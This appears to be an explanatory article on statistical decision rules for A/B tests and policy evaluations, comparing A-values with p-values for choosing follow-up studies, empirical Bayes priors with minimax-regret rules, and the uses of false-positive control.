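After a first round of tests, a company or a research funder may be able to repeat only some of them. In *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026) explain why it can be a poor choice to repeat the tests with the least conclusive results, those with the highest p-values.

The decision maker has three options after the first study: adopt the policy, reject it, or run a second study at cost *c* and then decide. The rule that minimizes maximum regret, including the cost of the second study, is to adopt if the estimate is more than τ standard errors above zero, reject if it is more than τ standard errors below zero, and otherwise collect more data. The threshold τ increases as *c* falls. For a second study as precise as the first, τ reaches the conventional 1.96 only if *c* is about 0.15% of the first study's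 standard error, or 0.006 minutes in the streaming example.

The rule implies a highest cost at which a second study is still worthwhile, which they call the *A-value*. It rises with the p-value for a given standard error. It is also proportional to the standard error for a given p-value, because a noisier study allows larger mistakes.

Ranking by p-value ignores this second factor. If half the studies have a standard error of 1, half have a standard error of 10, and the true effects in both halves are the same number of standard errors from zero, the p-values in the two halves look alike. About half of the follow-up money then goes to the precise studies, where each follow-up prevents only a tenth as much regret. Adding studies doesn't help, because the split stays the same. Epanomeritakis and Viviano prove that funding the studies with the highest A-values per dollar brings the worst-case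 average regret close to the lowest attainable as the number of studies grows. Ranking by p-value alone, or by standard error alone, has no such guarantee. If all studies are equally precise and follow-ups cost the same, the A-value and the p-value give the same ranking.

They applied the method to 42 evaluations of programmes that give cash to poor households. For a $10 million rollout with benefits lasting a year, the break-even cost of a second study had a median of about $3,500 but a mean of about $309,000, because most programmes needed no further research and a few needed a lot. A second study was worth up to $6.8 million for the programme in Nepal, compared with $3.4 million for one in Kenya, because Nepal's standard error was two and a half times as large. Ranking by p-value would have put Kenya first, since its estimate was almost exactly zero, with a p-value of about 0.98, compared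 with about 0.92 in Nepal.

A prior fitted to all 42 programmes leads to different choices. When a programme's estimate is very imprecise, this approach relies mostly on the fitted prior, and one more study is unlikely to change the recommendation. The A-value is highest for these same programmes. Which answer is better depends on whether the other countries' results are a good guide to Nepal.

### What a prior is worth

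The next table quantifies this dispute for the streaming example. It gives Bayes regret in minutes per test, assuming no launch cost, a mean effect of −1 and a standard error of 4. In the last column, the company mistakenly uses the standard deviation from the other row.

| True standard deviation of effects | Empirical success rule | One-sided 5% test | Bayes rule, correct prior | Bayes rule, wrong prior |
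|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 1.49 |
| 1 minute | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.34 |

Knowing the correct prior greatly improves the launch decision when effects vary little, but hardly improves it when they vary widely, because the empirical success rule, which launches every change with a positive estimate, then does almost as well. When effects vary little, only about one change in six helps, and the empirical success rule does worse than never launching anything. The 5% test is nearly the best rule in this case, even though its maximum regret is almost five times that of the empirical success rule.

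Using a wrong prior can be worse than using none. A company that believes effects have a standard deviation of 1 when the true value is 5 sets its threshold at 16 minutes, launches almost nothing and loses 97% of the attainable gain. A mistake about the mean can matter much less. If the company thinks the average effect is +1 instead of −1, but has the correct standard deviation of 5, its regret rises only from 0.43 to 0.46.

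People who prefer maximum regret can point out that the empirical success rule never has an expected regret above 0.170*s*, which is 0.68 minutes here, so its average cannot exceed 0.68 minutes under any prior. The Bayes rule with the 16-minute threshold can have an expected regret of 10 minutes. Sudijono and colleagues otherwise favour estimated priors, but they recommend the zero threshold for new programmes with no history. They prove that it also minimizes maximum regret over a set of tests with different standard errors.

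A Bayesian can reply that the guarantee protects against states that hardly ever occur. A company that has run several hundred tests of small changes ignores what it learned from them if it prepares for a 3-minute effect in every new test. This reply is strong when the next change resembles the past ones, but weaker when the company has used up its easiest improvements, moved into a new kind of product or kept poor records.

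Poor records of past experiments can lead a company to launch useless changes more often. Schultzberg and Frånberg estimated priors from simulated archives and used them in a procedure that adjusts for the share of changes with no effect. Each experiment had ten metrics, and the company launched if any of them passed. With the correct prior, about 7% of experiments without any real effect led to a launch. This rose to about 20% if the archive contained only significant results, and a larger archive of the same kind did not reduce it. Combining programmes with different shares of useless changes gave about 10%. Schultzberg and Frånberg suggest a minimum of around 200 past experiments per programme, which many companies don't have.

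Epanomeritakis and Viviano show how to mix the two approaches when deciding whether to collect more data, for priors that are symmetric around zero. The decision maker chooses a weight λ between 0 and 1. The mixed rule achieves at least a fraction λ of the Bayes rule's improvement in average regret and takes on at most the same fraction of the Bayes rule's extra worst-case regret. Someone who half trusts a prior can set λ to one half, but the theory doesn't provide a way to determine how much trust a particular archive deserves.

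### Uses for false-positive control

The Bayes rule has a lenient threshold, so many harmful changes pass it. When effects have a standard deviation of 5 minutes, about 24% of the changes launched under the rule reduce viewing, compared with about 5% under the one-sided 5% test. But these harmful changes reduce viewing by 2.1 minutes on average, while the helpful ones increase it by 4.3. The company launches 40% of its ideas under the Bayes rule and 12% under the stricter test, which would lower its total gain by 41%.

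The share of false positives is a poor guide to whether to launch a change, but it matters more when a company draws general lessons from its tests. If engineers spend a year building on a feature that never worked, the wasted work is a far greater loss than the feature's own small effect. Sudijono and colleagues suggest that companies launch a change if its expected effect is positive, but require statistical significance before investing in further ideas based on it. They know of little empirical or theoretical evidence on how much false positives slow later innovation.

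As with drug approvals, the share of significant results that are false depends on how rare useful ideas are. It is about 12% if 30% of changes have a real effect and a test at the 5% level detects 85% of those. A company that wants to limit this share therefore needs to estimate what fraction of its ideas work, and that estimate comes from the same archive as the prior.

Incentives may be another reason for caution. A product team that earns credit for every launch is in much the same position as a drug company seeking approval, and a low threshold may encourage it to test weak ideas. When the average effect is negative, teams can also lower the Bayes threshold by running larger tests, and Sudijono and colleagues warn that each team will therefore want more users than is best for the company. They suggest that the company set test sizes for the whole programme instead of leaving them to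 each team.
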